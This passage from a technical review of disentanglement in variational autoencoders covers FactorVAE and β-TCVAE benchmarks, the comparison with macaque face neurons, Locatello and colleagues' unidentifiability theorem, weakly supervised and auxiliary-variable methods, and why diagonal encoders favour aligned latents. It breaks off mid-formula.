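The image that produced z usually makes z far more probable than other images do. A batch chosen without regard to z would probably miss that image and underestimate q(z), so the method always includes it and reduces its weight accordingly. The estimate is still too low on average, but the method needs no additional network.

FactorVAE trains a classifier alongside the VAE. The classifier sees real codes and shuffled codes, in which each latent's values have been reassigned at random among the images in the batch. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each latent but destroys any dependence between latents. If D(z) is the classifier's probability that z is a real code, then

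TC(z) ≈ E[ln(D(z) / (1 − D(z)))]

where the average is over real codes. If the classifier can only guess, D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. If it gives every real code a probability of 0.8, the estimate is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Kim and Mnih found that their classifier consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value nevertheless fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ, so the estimate was good enough to guide the encoder.

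FactorVAE's second network may make it more sensitive to design choices. When Chen and colleagues trained FactorVAE on dSprites with fully connected layers, it scored worse than the β-VAE, even though they had tuned its penalty and given it twice as many training steps.

### Evidence from benchmarks and traversals

On dSprites, Kim and Mnih compared models with about the same reconstruction error, using their own FactorVAE metric. The best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 over ten training runs, against about 0.73 for the best β-VAE. On 3DShapes, the top average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5 per cent lower (3,515 against 3,570).

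On dSprites, both methods' best models found position and size but had trouble with orientation and shape, especially the β-VAE's. Kim and Mnih think this is partly because shape has only three values and the latents are continuous. On 3DShapes, the best runs captured every factor, but across many runs both methods had trouble separating shape from size.

Some of the older evidence for the β-VAE is weaker than it looks, because the metric its inventors proposed can give a perfect score to a code that leaves out a factor. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify which factor the experimenter held fixed. If the code separates all but one of the factors, the classifier can identify the missing one by elimination. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that scored 100 per cent on dSprites without encoding orientation.

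Chen and colleagues give the most direct evidence that total correlation matters. They trained β-TCVAEs with a range of β values on dSprites and on synthetic faces, with 40 runs for each value. Settings with lower average total correlation had a higher average MIG, though this relationship was weaker for β-VAEs. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, so the harm seems to come from raising that penalty above its normal level. However, the best β-TCVAE run on dSprites had only a slightly higher MIG than the best β-VAE run (0.53 against 0.50). The main advantage was in typical runs, though about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly.

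The factors in those tests were independent, which suits a method that encourages independent latents. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested uneven sampling of head poses, with the most common pose up to four times as frequent as the rarest. The β-TCVAE still had better median scores than the β-VAE, but both were less likely to disentangle the factors when the sampling was uneven.

For photographs, they relied on traversals. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they identified 15 attributes in a β-TCVAE's latents, including baldness, face width and skin colour. By their own labels, some latents combined properties. One covered both moustaches and glasses, and another both smiles and shadow. These latents are meaningful in the sense that a person can describe them, but they don't carry one factor each.

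Low total correlation also doesn't show by itself that a model has separated the factors, since latents that carry no information about the input are independent too. Kim and Mnih therefore stress that comparisons need to control for reconstruction error.

### A comparison with neurons in the macaque brain

The benchmarks test latents against factors that a programmer chose. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared latents with neurons instead. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in AM, a face-processing area of the macaque brain, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on the same photographs and tested whether single latents matched single neurons.

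Their alignment score works much like the DCI completeness score, with neurons in place of factors. A regression predicts each neuron's firing rate from the latents, and the score is high if one latent accounts for most of the prediction, even if that latent also predicts many other neurons. The scores of the 51 β-VAEs in this comparison did not differ reliably from those of equally small groups of real neurons matched against the whole population. The β-VAEs also scored higher than every alternative the researchers tried, including plain VAEs, a face-recognition network and a largely handcrafted model of faces. When the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with weighted mixtures of them, the β-VAE scores dropped sharply. Mixing the responses mostly rearranges the population's information, so the match was specific to individual neurons.

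In a larger set of 400 β-VAEs with 40 values of β, models with more disentangled latents matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96. The relationship held even among models with the same β, so changes in the penalty alone did not explain it. The researchers measured disentanglement with a score that can be computed without a list of the true factors.

This is good evidence that the β-VAE learned something about faces that isn't an artefact of synthetic benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the latents are the true factors, because the brain may use a convenient code that does not match the causes of the image. People also found the latents only moderately easy to name. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to label 11 latents from 17 options, and on average 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, against 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement on individual latents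 ranged from 10.9 to 70.5 per cent.

The match to the brain may be incomplete too. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a later study of face processing in humans, found that the latents of its VAE did not seem to represent fine details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose. Earlier research had found that the primate face areas do represent such details.

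### The objection that β controls overlap

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that β mainly controls overlap, or how much the code distributions of different inputs cover the same region. Too little overlap turns the code into a lookup table in which neighbouring codes can stand for unrelated images, while too much leaves each code with little information about its image. An intermediate amount helps, which is why a very large β can be harmful. Burgess and colleagues also treated overlap as central, so the dispute is about whether increasing it aligns latents with factors.

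For a normal prior and a normal encoder, Mathieu and colleagues prove that β-VAE training is equivalent, apart from a rescaling of the code, to maximising

ELBO(x) + ((β − 1) / 2) × log|S(x)|

where |S(x)| is the determinant of the encoder's covariance matrix for the input x, a measure of how widely its noise spreads. Raising β thus adds a reward for noisier codes. The reward does not depend on where the encoder places the means, and it stays the same if the whole code rotates.

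They also prove that the full β-VAE objective has this symmetry when the prior is equally wide in every direction. Suppose one latent tracks a shape's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the latents track the two diagonals instead, and the decoder can undo the rotation. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the divergence, because the rotation leaves the prior unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favour the original code over the rotated one.

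Mathieu and colleagues' experiments on dSprites agreed with the theory. They averaged over 100 trained networks for each setting and found no gain in the FactorVAE metric from raising β with the standard prior. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Mnih, whose best β-VAE on the same images and metric had β = 4. Scores vary widely between training runs, and Kim and Mnih averaged over only ten, so chance may explain part of the difference. When Mathieu and colleagues gave each latent a prior of a different width, which breaks the symmetry, the scores improved at the same reconstruction error.

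The proof rotates the encoder's noise together with the code, but a standard encoder adds noise to each latent separately, so it usually cannot produce the rotated noise. Mathieu and colleagues concede that β can then affect alignment indirectly, and Burgess and colleagues' hypothesis already relied on the noise being separate for each latent. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a larger β is enough to align latents with factors, but β may still strengthen an alignment that has another source.

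Penalising total correlation does not fully resolve the objection either. The rotated code can also have independent latents, as in the earlier sum-and-difference example, and then both codes have zero total correlation. The penalty can distinguish them only if rotation makes the latents dependent.

Mathieu and colleagues propose building the desired structure into the prior, and point out that independence is only one possible structure. In an experiment on clothing images, they used a prior that encourages most latents to be near zero for each image, along with a penalty that pulls the aggregate posterior towards that prior. The model then encoded trousers, dresses and shirts mostly in different latents, and varying one latent changed the gap between trouser legs.

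### The same aim with newer generative models

Recent methods often pursue disentanglement without a VAE. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching model, which moves random noise step by step towards a realistic image. An encoder converts an image into 20 vectors, called tokens, that guide the movement. The model divides each predicted movement among the tokens, and a penalty discourages different tokens from controlling the same parts of it. This penalty acts on the generation process, whereas total correlation measures dependence between latents across a dataset.

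They compared their method with VAEs, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models on three sets of computer-rendered images: Cars3D, 3DShapes and MPI3D-toy. The table shows the DCI disentanglement scores for some of these methods, including DyGA, a diffusion method from 2025.

| Method | Type | Cars3D | 3DShapes | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | VAE | 0.161 | 0.611 | 0.240 |
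| β-TCVAE | VAE | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 |
| DAVA | VAE | 0.230 | 0.780 | 0.300 |
| DyGA | Diffusion | 0.414 | 0.938 | 0.627 |
| Chi and colleagues | Flow matching | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 |

The newer models score much higher than the VAEs, but the new penalty accounts for little of the gap. Without the penalty, the flow-matching model still scored 0.637 on MPI3D-toy, more than twice the best VAE score. Changing how the network reads the tokens lowered the score more, to 0.440. The model also works on images that a pretrained network has already compressed. These results are stronger evidence for the newer architecture as a whole than for stronger penalties.

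The tokens also differ from VAE latents because each is a vector and can hold several numbers. Using 30 tokens instead of 10 raised the disentanglement score on MPI3D-toy from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness from 0.609 to 0.573. Individual tokens became more specific to one factor, while the information about each factor became more spread out across tokens.

The only real photographs in the study are from CelebA. Chi and colleagues used them to measure how much better the best coordinate of the code predicts a labelled attribute than the second-best does. Their model scored 0.913, against 0.905 for DyGA and 0.137 for FactorVAE. This shows that single coordinates correspond to attributes such as those in CelebA's labels, but the labels do not cover every factor behind a photograph. Chi and colleagues also swapped one token between two images to see whether only one property changed,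 but they used rendered scenes for this.

Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, worked with sound instead of images. Their model, which has an encoder but no decoder, splits a signal into frequency components and gives each component its own group of latents. They compared it with VAEs, β-VAEs and simpler statistical methods on simulated vowels and real speech recordings. On the real speech, their model scored higher on disentanglement and informativeness but lower on modularity, a measure of whether each latent responds to only one factor. Large self-supervised audio models produced even more informative codes. They found that the groups of latents in their model became specific to single factors when those factors occupied different frequency bands, so the method's success depends on how well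 the chosen decomposition fits the data.

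## The case that unlabelled data cannot single out the true factors

The rotation argument that Mathieu and colleagues made against the β-VAE extends to any method that learns from unlabelled data alone. Two different sets of factors can produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. In that case, collecting more images cannot show which set is the true one.

Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each. Reordering or rescaling the latents does not harm disentanglement, because a latent that encodes size in inches instead of centimetres still encodes only size.

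### Hue and size, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose that a program draws coloured discs. It chooses a hue, on a scale from blue to red, and a size, each independently from a standard normal distribution. Now rotate this pair of factors by 45 degrees:

u = (hue + size) / √2

v = (size − hue) / √2

A disc with the code (1, 1), which is redder and larger than average, gets the new code (1.41, 0). The new latents, u and v, are independent and each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so they fit the usual VAE prior exactly as well as hue and size do.

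A decoder for the new code only has to undo the rotation, by computing hue as (u − v) / √2 and size as (u + v) / √2, and then draw the disc as before. It produces the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u alone makes a disc redder and larger, and raising v alone makes it bluer and larger, so each new latent mixes the two factors. Nothing in the images marks hue and size as the real factors, though most people would call them that.

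The problem seems to come from the normal distribution, because a rotation leaves it unchanged. If hue and size were instead uniform between −1 and 1, their possible values would fill a square, and the rotation would turn the square into a diamond. At the tip, where u is 1.41, v could only be 0, so u and v would no longer be independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover sources from linear mixtures, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. It works as long as at most one source is normally distributed.

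A VAE's decoder is nonlinear, however, so the clue disappears. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that if nothing limits the function that mixes the sources, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, in a table of people's heights and weights, each weight can be replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so height and percentile are independent, and a nonlinear function can rebuild the original table from them. Replacing each height with its percentile among people of the same weight works just as well. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, because if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the independent components.

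Hyvärinen and Pajunen also found that, in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues argue that a looser restriction on the function, under which different factors change the image in orthogonal directions, can also make the factors identifiable. Order in time can also help identify the factors. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 result as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure.

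### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied this line of reasoning to disentanglement. Their theorem assumes a code z with at least two latents, which are independent and have a probability density. It concludes that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, each mapping the set of possible codes onto itself, for which

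f(z) has the same distribution as z, and

∂fᵢ(z) / ∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every z.

The second line means that changing any one latent of z changes every latent of f(z). Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) completely entangled.

The proof constructs f in steps, which the disc example can illustrate if hue and size are now uniform between 0 and 1. The first step converts each value to the point with the same percentile on a standard normal curve, so a disc at (0.84, 0.84) moves to (1, 1). The second step rotates that point by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0). The third converts the values back to percentiles, giving (0.92, 0.50). Applied to all the discs, these steps produce two latents that are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each depends on both hue and size. Any rotation whose matrix contains no zeros works, so there are infinitely many such functions.

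Suppose some method finds a representation perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second generative model could have f(z) as its true factors and a decoder that first undoes f. Its images would have exactly the same distribution, but the same representation would be completely entangled with respect to f(z). The method received only images, so it cannot distinguish the two models and must fail for at least one of them. This holds even with unlimited data, because the theorem compares whole distributions rather than samples.

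The theorem covers only independent latents, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that a VAE-type model is unidentifiable with any prior that stays the same for every input. Choosing a different fixed prior therefore does not make the model identifiable unless something else restricts it.

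The theorem rules out a guarantee that unlabelled data will reveal the true factors, but a particular trained VAE may still have meaningful latents. Anyone with enough labelled images can check whether, for example, its third latent tracks size. Locatello and colleagues write that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To exploit it, the method needs an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that does not come from the data, and this bias must suit the dataset. A method that always preferred hue and size to u and v would give the wrong answer if the program that drew the discs had used u and v.

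### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods had a bias strong enough to be useful. They trained six VAE variants (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE) on seven datasets: 3DShapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys), dSprites, and three variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. They trained each variant on each dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength to vary the chance elements of training. They scored the resulting 12,600 models, which all had the same network design and ten latents, on six disentanglement metrics.

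They then measured how well they could predict a model's score from how it was trained. Method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, leaving 41 per cent to the random seed. A good run with a poor penalty strength could often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best across datasets and metrics, although the researchers acknowledge that other penalty strengths might have favoured particular methods.

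Such large differences between seeds make a high average score a poor guide to any one trained model. The methods probably do have a bias towards codes aligned with the factors, but it is too weak to rely on in a single run. With two latents, four orientations line up with the factors, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the angle were random, about one run in nine would land within 5 degrees of one of them, and runs that separated six factors would be far rarer. Yet Kim and Mnih's best runs captured all six factors of 3DShapes.

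The total correlation penalty applies to sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, but most researchers use the encoder's means as the representation. As the penalty grew, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell while that of the means generally rose, which weakens the case for the penalty. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises correlation between the means directly. Noise can make sampled latents look independent even when their means are correlated. If two nearly unused latents have means with a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise with a standard deviation close to 1 reduces the correlation to about 0.009.

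Even if many runs fail, a user could train several models and keep the best, but they would need a way to recognise it. Locatello and colleagues checked quantities that can be computed without labels: the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, the ELBO and the estimated total correlation. None consistently tracked the disentanglement scores across datasets.

They also chose the method and penalty strength on one labelled dataset and used them on another. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model, with a new random seed in every case.

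| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings that worked on one dataset gave only a small advantage on another over a coin flip, which would give about 50 per cent, and they could not be used to tell which of the new runs had gone well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the later journal version of the study, repeats the conclusion that well-disentangled models seemingly cannot be identified without supervision.

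Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They divided its accuracy after 100 training examples by its accuracy after 10,000, and found that models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because few of their models were reliably disentangled.

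### Adding a few labels

The theorem applies when a method receives only images, so an obvious remedy is to add a few labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested how many labelled images are enough. They assumed that someone had recorded the factor values for 100 or 1,000 images. One hundred images are about 0.01 per cent of dSprites and about 0.5 per cent of Cars3D.

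Their first approach was to train VAEs without labels, as before, and use the labels only to choose among the finished models. The researchers trained 23,040 models in groups of 36 and picked the best of each group by its score on the labelled images. They compared these scores with scores on 10,000 further images. MIG and the DCI disentanglement score generally agreed well with the larger sample when computed from only 100 labelled images. Another metric, SAP, was less reliable with so few labels, partly because computing it requires training classifiers, and a factor can have more possible values than there are labelled images. The type of car in Cars3D, for example, has 183.

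The selection still worked with imprecise labels, both when the researchers grouped each factor's values into at most five bins and when they gave each label a 10 per cent chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors weakened the agreement more, but it remained high. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors exactly.

Their second approach used the labels during training, by adding a term that rewards the encoder when its latents match the known factor values. With as few as 100 labels, this produced better disentanglement scores than using the labels only to select models. They trained more than 52,000 models in total, including these.

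These results fit the theorem, because the labels are observations of the factors themselves. They also affect how to read older successes, because a researcher who inspects latent traversals and publishes the model whose latents look most meaningful has supplied supervision. Locatello and colleagues argue that such supervision should be explicit. The main limitation is that someone must know which factors to label. For the discs, labels for hue and size would select one code, and labels for u and v would select the other. All four datasets also come with complete lists of factors, so the experiments don't show how well labelling would work on data whose factors nobody can name.

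### Comparing images in pairs

Sometimes it is easier to say what two images have in common than to measure each factor. Two discs with (hue, size) values of (1, 1) and (0, 1) differ only in hue, so only one latent changes in a code with separate latents for hue and size. In the rotated code, both latents change, from (1.41, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). A method that favours codes in which as few latents as possible change within each pair can therefore rule out the rotated code, even though single images provide no basis for doing so.

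*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of this kind. It assumes that the second image is the first with some, but not all, of its factors randomly reset. The method generally does not require knowing which factors changed or how many. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a camera filming a robot arm. Between two frames close in time, some joint angles will probably have changed and others stayed the same, so ordinary video can supply the pairs.

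The source of the pairs determines what a model can learn from them. If two joints always move together, no pair shows one moving without the other, so the pairs provide no basis for assigning the joints separate latents. The same applies to discs whose hue and size always change together.

More controlled pairs allow more specific guarantees. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties of a latent. It is consistent if holding it fixed also holds its factor fixed, and restrictive if changing it changes no other factor. Pairs that share the value of a chosen factor guarantee consistency, while pairs that differ only in that factor guarantee restrictiveness. A latent needs both properties to match its factor. One that stored hue and size together, for example, would be consistent for hue, but changing it could also change the size.

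People can also judge pairs of examples directly. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2019) used yes-or-no answers or graded scores for how similar two examples were with respect to one chosen factor. Adding these judgements to VAE training improved disentanglement substantially. This method also requires the user to decide in advance which factor matters.

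### Knowing which group an image came from

Khemakhem and colleagues replace the VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on an auxiliary variable. This is an extra observation that accompanies each input, such as a class label, the time of a recording, or the previous measurement in a series. Their model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, assumes that the latents are independent given the auxiliary variable. The training objective is still an ELBO, but the divergence term compares the encoder's distribution with the prior for the input's value of the auxiliary variable.

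The disc example shows why this helps. Suppose the discs come in two labelled batches. In batch A, hue has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1, and in batch B the variances are reversed. Hue and size are independent within each batch. The covariance of the rotated latents u and v is half the variance of size minus half that of hue, which is −1.5 in batch A and 1.5 in batch B. Requiring independence within each batch therefore rules out u and v. The covariance averages to zero over the two batches together, so detecting it requires the batch labels.

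Changing only the averages would not be enough. If hue tended to be redder in batch A and bluer in batch B, but every variance stayed at 1, u and v would remain independent within each batch, and the rotated code would fit as well as before. Khemakhem and colleagues prove more generally that when the latents are normal and only their means change, linear mixtures of the true factors cannot be ruled out.

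To rule out nonlinear mixtures too, the theorem requires the auxiliary variable to take at least nk + 1 values, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of quantities that control each latent's distribution. These values must change the distributions in sufficiently different ways. If both the mean and the variance can change, two latents require at least five values and ten latents require at least 21. The decoder must also map different codes to different noise-free outputs. Under these and some technical conditions, the model recovers each true factor in its own latent, though the factors may be in a different order and each may be rescaled separately, possibly nonlinearly.

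That guarantee concerns the model, and it extends to a trained network only under further assumptions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists them: unlimited data, an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder family that includes the true posterior, and training that finds the global optimum. No real VAE meets all of these, so experiments have to show how close one can get.

Khemakhem and colleagues ran their main test on artificial signals divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, with the segment number as the auxiliary variable. A neural network mixed the true sources into five observed signals. The researchers scored each model by matching each source with its own latent and averaging the correlations. With five latents, the iVAE scored above 95 per cent, while a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. This supports the theory, but the researchers generated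 the data to fit its assumptions.

They had no such ground truth for brain scans, so they could only check whether the causal connections they inferred from the iVAE's latents were anatomically possible. Two were not, although both could have reflected indirect effects.

In the published version, Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the result held for discrete observations, but they later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover data such as the black-and-white pixels of dSprites, though their experiments still suggest that something similar may be true for discrete observations.

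### Learning from experiments and their outcomes

Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues extend the idea of added information to scientific experiments. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), they train a model to predict the result of a particular action on a physical system. The action doesn't change the system's hidden properties, but different actions reveal different ones. For instance, an object's measured weight depends on its mass, while the force on it in a fixed electric field depends on its charge.

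Suppose a model must predict the outcomes of weighing the object, placing it in the electric field, and doing both. It should use only as many latents for each prediction as the outcome requires. A code that stores mass and charge separately needs one latent for the weight, one for the electric force and two for the combined experiment. A code that stores mass and mass plus charge can also make every prediction, but it needs both latents to work out the electric force, so the requirement excludes it. If nobody performs the electric experiment on its own, the second code needs no more latents than the first, so only mass is sure to get its own latent.

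Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove a general version of this. If several actions need some of the same latents, any two codes that meet the requirement must agree on the information in those shared latents, which cannot include information about any other factor. The theorem isolates a single factor only when the actions share exactly one latent, because two or more shared latents can still mix with each other. It does not cover latents that only one action uses, and it assumes that the observation fully determines each outcome.

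Their network, VAIR, has one encoder that takes the observation and outputs the mean of each latent, and another that takes the action and outputs how much noise to add. The divergence term is lower when there is more noise, so training tends to obscure any latent that is not needed for a given action. In a test with four artificial factors, one action depended on the first two and the other on the last three, so they shared only the second factor. Over 20 training runs, VAIR separated this factor almost completely, as measured by the MIG score. VAEs that received the action in the decoder did better than one trained without actions, but clearly worse than VAIR. VAIR's scores for the other three factors were much lower, which is consistent with the theorem.

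A simulated physics experiment shows how much the recovered factors depend on the choice of actions. The model had to predict a particle's path after a collision, which depends on its mass, and its path in an electric field, which depends only on its ratio of charge to mass. One latent learned the mass, and the other learned the ratio instead of the charge. Predicting the path in the field takes one latent with the ratio, but would take two with mass and charge. The model had found the right factors for the available experiments, though they were not the two the researchers had expected.

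The guarantee also depends on control over the experiment. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field that they did not treat as an action, both paths depended on both mass and charge. Each prediction then needed both latents, so training did not favour separating mass from charge, and each latent encoded a mixture of the two.

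## The case that the encoder's simplified form aligns latents with factors

The latents of trained VAEs align with the true factors more often than expected by chance, even though unlabelled images cannot determine which of two equally good codes matches those factors. Training must therefore favour some codes over others. Several researchers attribute this preference to a simplification in the standard encoder, which treats the latents as uncorrelated for each input by giving them a diagonal covariance matrix. Because of this simplification, rotating the code can change the ELBO even when the distribution of images stays the same.

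### The price of a rotated code

If the decoder in the earlier coloured-disc example is linear, raising a latent by 1 always adds the same pattern of changes to the pixels. This pattern is the latent's column, and L is its squared length, the sum of the squared pixel changes. Two columns are orthogonal if their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero, for example when the two latents change entirely different pixels.

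Suppose that hue and size are independent standard normal factors with orthogonal columns, and that L is 9 for hue and 1 for size. The decoder's distribution for each pixel is normal with a variance of 1. If the encoder adds noise with variance s to a latent, the noise passes through the decoder and lowers the reconstruction term by 0.5 × L × s on average. Reducing the noise improves the reconstruction but increases the divergence, which contains the term 0.5 × (s − 1 − ln s). The two losses together are smallest when s = 1 / (1 + L), where they add up to

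cost of a latent = 0.5 × ln(1 + L)

Hue then adds 1.15 nats to the loss and size adds 0.35, about 1.50 in total. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives the mixed latents u and v. Their columns each have a squared length of 5, the average of 9 and 1, so each latent adds 0.90 nats, about 1.79 in total. The rest of the ELBO does not change, so storing hue and size separately raises the ELBO by about 0.29 nats per image.

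The extra loss arises because a disc's hue can be inferred from an image more precisely than its size. In the rotated code, the errors in u and v therefore have a correlation of about 0.67, which a diagonal encoder cannot represent. Its best approximation has less noise than the true posterior (a variance of 0.17 for each latent instead of 0.30), which increases the divergence.

An encoder with a full covariance can represent the correlation, so its penalty is 1.50 nats however the code is rotated. The advantage of aligned latents also disappears if both factors affect the image equally strongly, because the rotated columns then have the same lengths as the original ones.

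| Squared column lengths | Encoder covariance | Cost with separate factors | Cost after rotating by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | Diagonal | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 9 and 9 | Diagonal | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 9 and 1 | Full | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The preference for alignment can also be very weak. With lengths of 9 and 1, a rotation of 5 degrees raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so there is little pressure during training to correct a slight misalignment. With lengths of 9 and 8, even a rotation of 45 degrees raises it by only about 0.001 nats.

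The example also helps explain the effect of β. In a β-VAE with the same decoder, each latent adds (β / 2) × ln(1 + L / β) to the loss. For lengths of 9 and 1, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the advantage of the separate code from 0.29 to 0.44 nats, but at β = 100 the advantage is only 0.07. The diagonal covariance creates the preference for the separate code and β changes its strength, which fits Mathieu and colleagues' concession that β can affect alignment indirectly.

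### From a linear decoder to a trained network

Real decoders are not linear, but a smooth decoder is nearly linear over a small enough region. A table called the Jacobian, with one column per latent, shows how a slight change in each latent would change the output at a given point. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) used this local view to extend the argument to nonlinear decoders in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

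They assume that each latent is either active, with very little noise, or passive, with so much noise that the decoder doesn't use it. This simplifies the formula for the divergence. On dSprites, the simplified formula stayed within 3 per cent of the true value for the last 97.8 per cent of training in a β-VAE with five latents, and the last 90.6 per cent in one with ten.

The encoder can then be thought of as dividing a fixed amount of precision among the active latents. It should give more to the latents with long columns, where noise does the most damage. With the best division, the remaining damage depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the slanted box that the columns span. For a given volume, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides meet at right angles, so training pushes the columns towards orthogonality.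 In one of Rolínek and colleagues' examples, rotating the code by 45 degrees more than doubled the smallest possible damage.

Their theorem states that every solution to this simplified problem has orthogonal columns, and that training cannot get stuck in a worse local solution. However, the problem allows a different rotation at each data point, while a real decoder uses one set of weights for all the data. The problem also holds the rest of the VAE fixed. The theorem therefore identifies a local pressure toward alignment during training, but it doesn't prove that training ends with an aligned code.

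Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, has the same preference and weakness. Rolínek and colleagues demonstrated the weakness by training linear β-VAEs on data with two factors. They used a score similar to MIG, based on how well each latent predicts each factor. When the factors had equal scales, the codes came out at arbitrary angles and scored 0.51 on average. The score rose to 0.76 when one factor had 1.2 times the scale of the other, and to 0.98 at 1.5 times. They conclude that the β-VAE looks for sources of variance rather than statistical independence. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) accepts this explanation and uses it to propose a way to choose among trained models without labels.

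The explanation refines Burgess and colleagues' hypothesis that factors separate because they contribute different amounts to reconstruction. Like that hypothesis, it does not cover the case where two factors contribute equally. For example, moving a white square sideways on a black background changes as many pixels as moving it up or down, so the columns for the two diagonal directions are orthogonal too. Something else has to explain why β-VAEs align latents with horizontal and vertical position on dSprites.

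### A penalty that remains when the noise vanishes

A sufficiently accurate decoder might be expected to remove the effect, since the encoder's noise shrinks as the decoder's distribution narrows. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, proved that it does not. They studied VAEs whose decoders have almost no noise and showed that the best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder. In this limit, the ELBO approaches the log-probability of the data minus the quantity

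penalty = Σₖ ln(length of column k) − ln(volume spanned by the columns)

The penalty is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. The separate code for hue and size has column lengths of 3 and 1 and a volume of 3, so its penalty is zero. The rotated code has two columns of length √5 and the same volume, so its penalty is ln 5 − ln 3, or about 0.51 nats. Removing the decoder's noise strengthens the preference for the separate code from 0.29 to 0.51 nats. The earlier claim that the ELBO becomes the exact log-probability in this limit is therefore wrong.

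To check the formula, Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder. As they reduced the decoder's noise, the ELBO approached the penalised value rather than the plain log-probability. They also generated data by a process with orthogonal columns, then distorted it to make the columns less orthogonal. Over 100 training runs, VAEs recovered the factors less well as the distortion increased.

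They then trained an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best run, the correlations between the latents and their factors ranged from 0.93 for size to 0.996 for horizontal position. They left out shape, because it is categorical, and rotation, because a symmetrical shape looks the same at several angles. dSprites includes both factors, so this was an easier test than dSprites.

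The proof assumes that the code has as many numbers as the input, whereas an image has thousands of pixels and its code perhaps ten latents. It also assumes an encoder flexible enough to find the best mean and noise for every input. Most importantly, a preference for orthogonal columns guarantees recovery of the true factors only if no other code with orthogonal columns fits the data. Reizinger and colleagues make a similar point about a 2020 paper by Kumar and Poole, which also studied how the encoder's form affects the decoder. They note that ruling out rotations does not imply recovering the true latents.

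### What a diagonal encoder leaves open

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, derives an exact formula for the best covariance when the encoder and decoder both use normal distributions. For the best normal posterior, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1 / (β × σ²)) × E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

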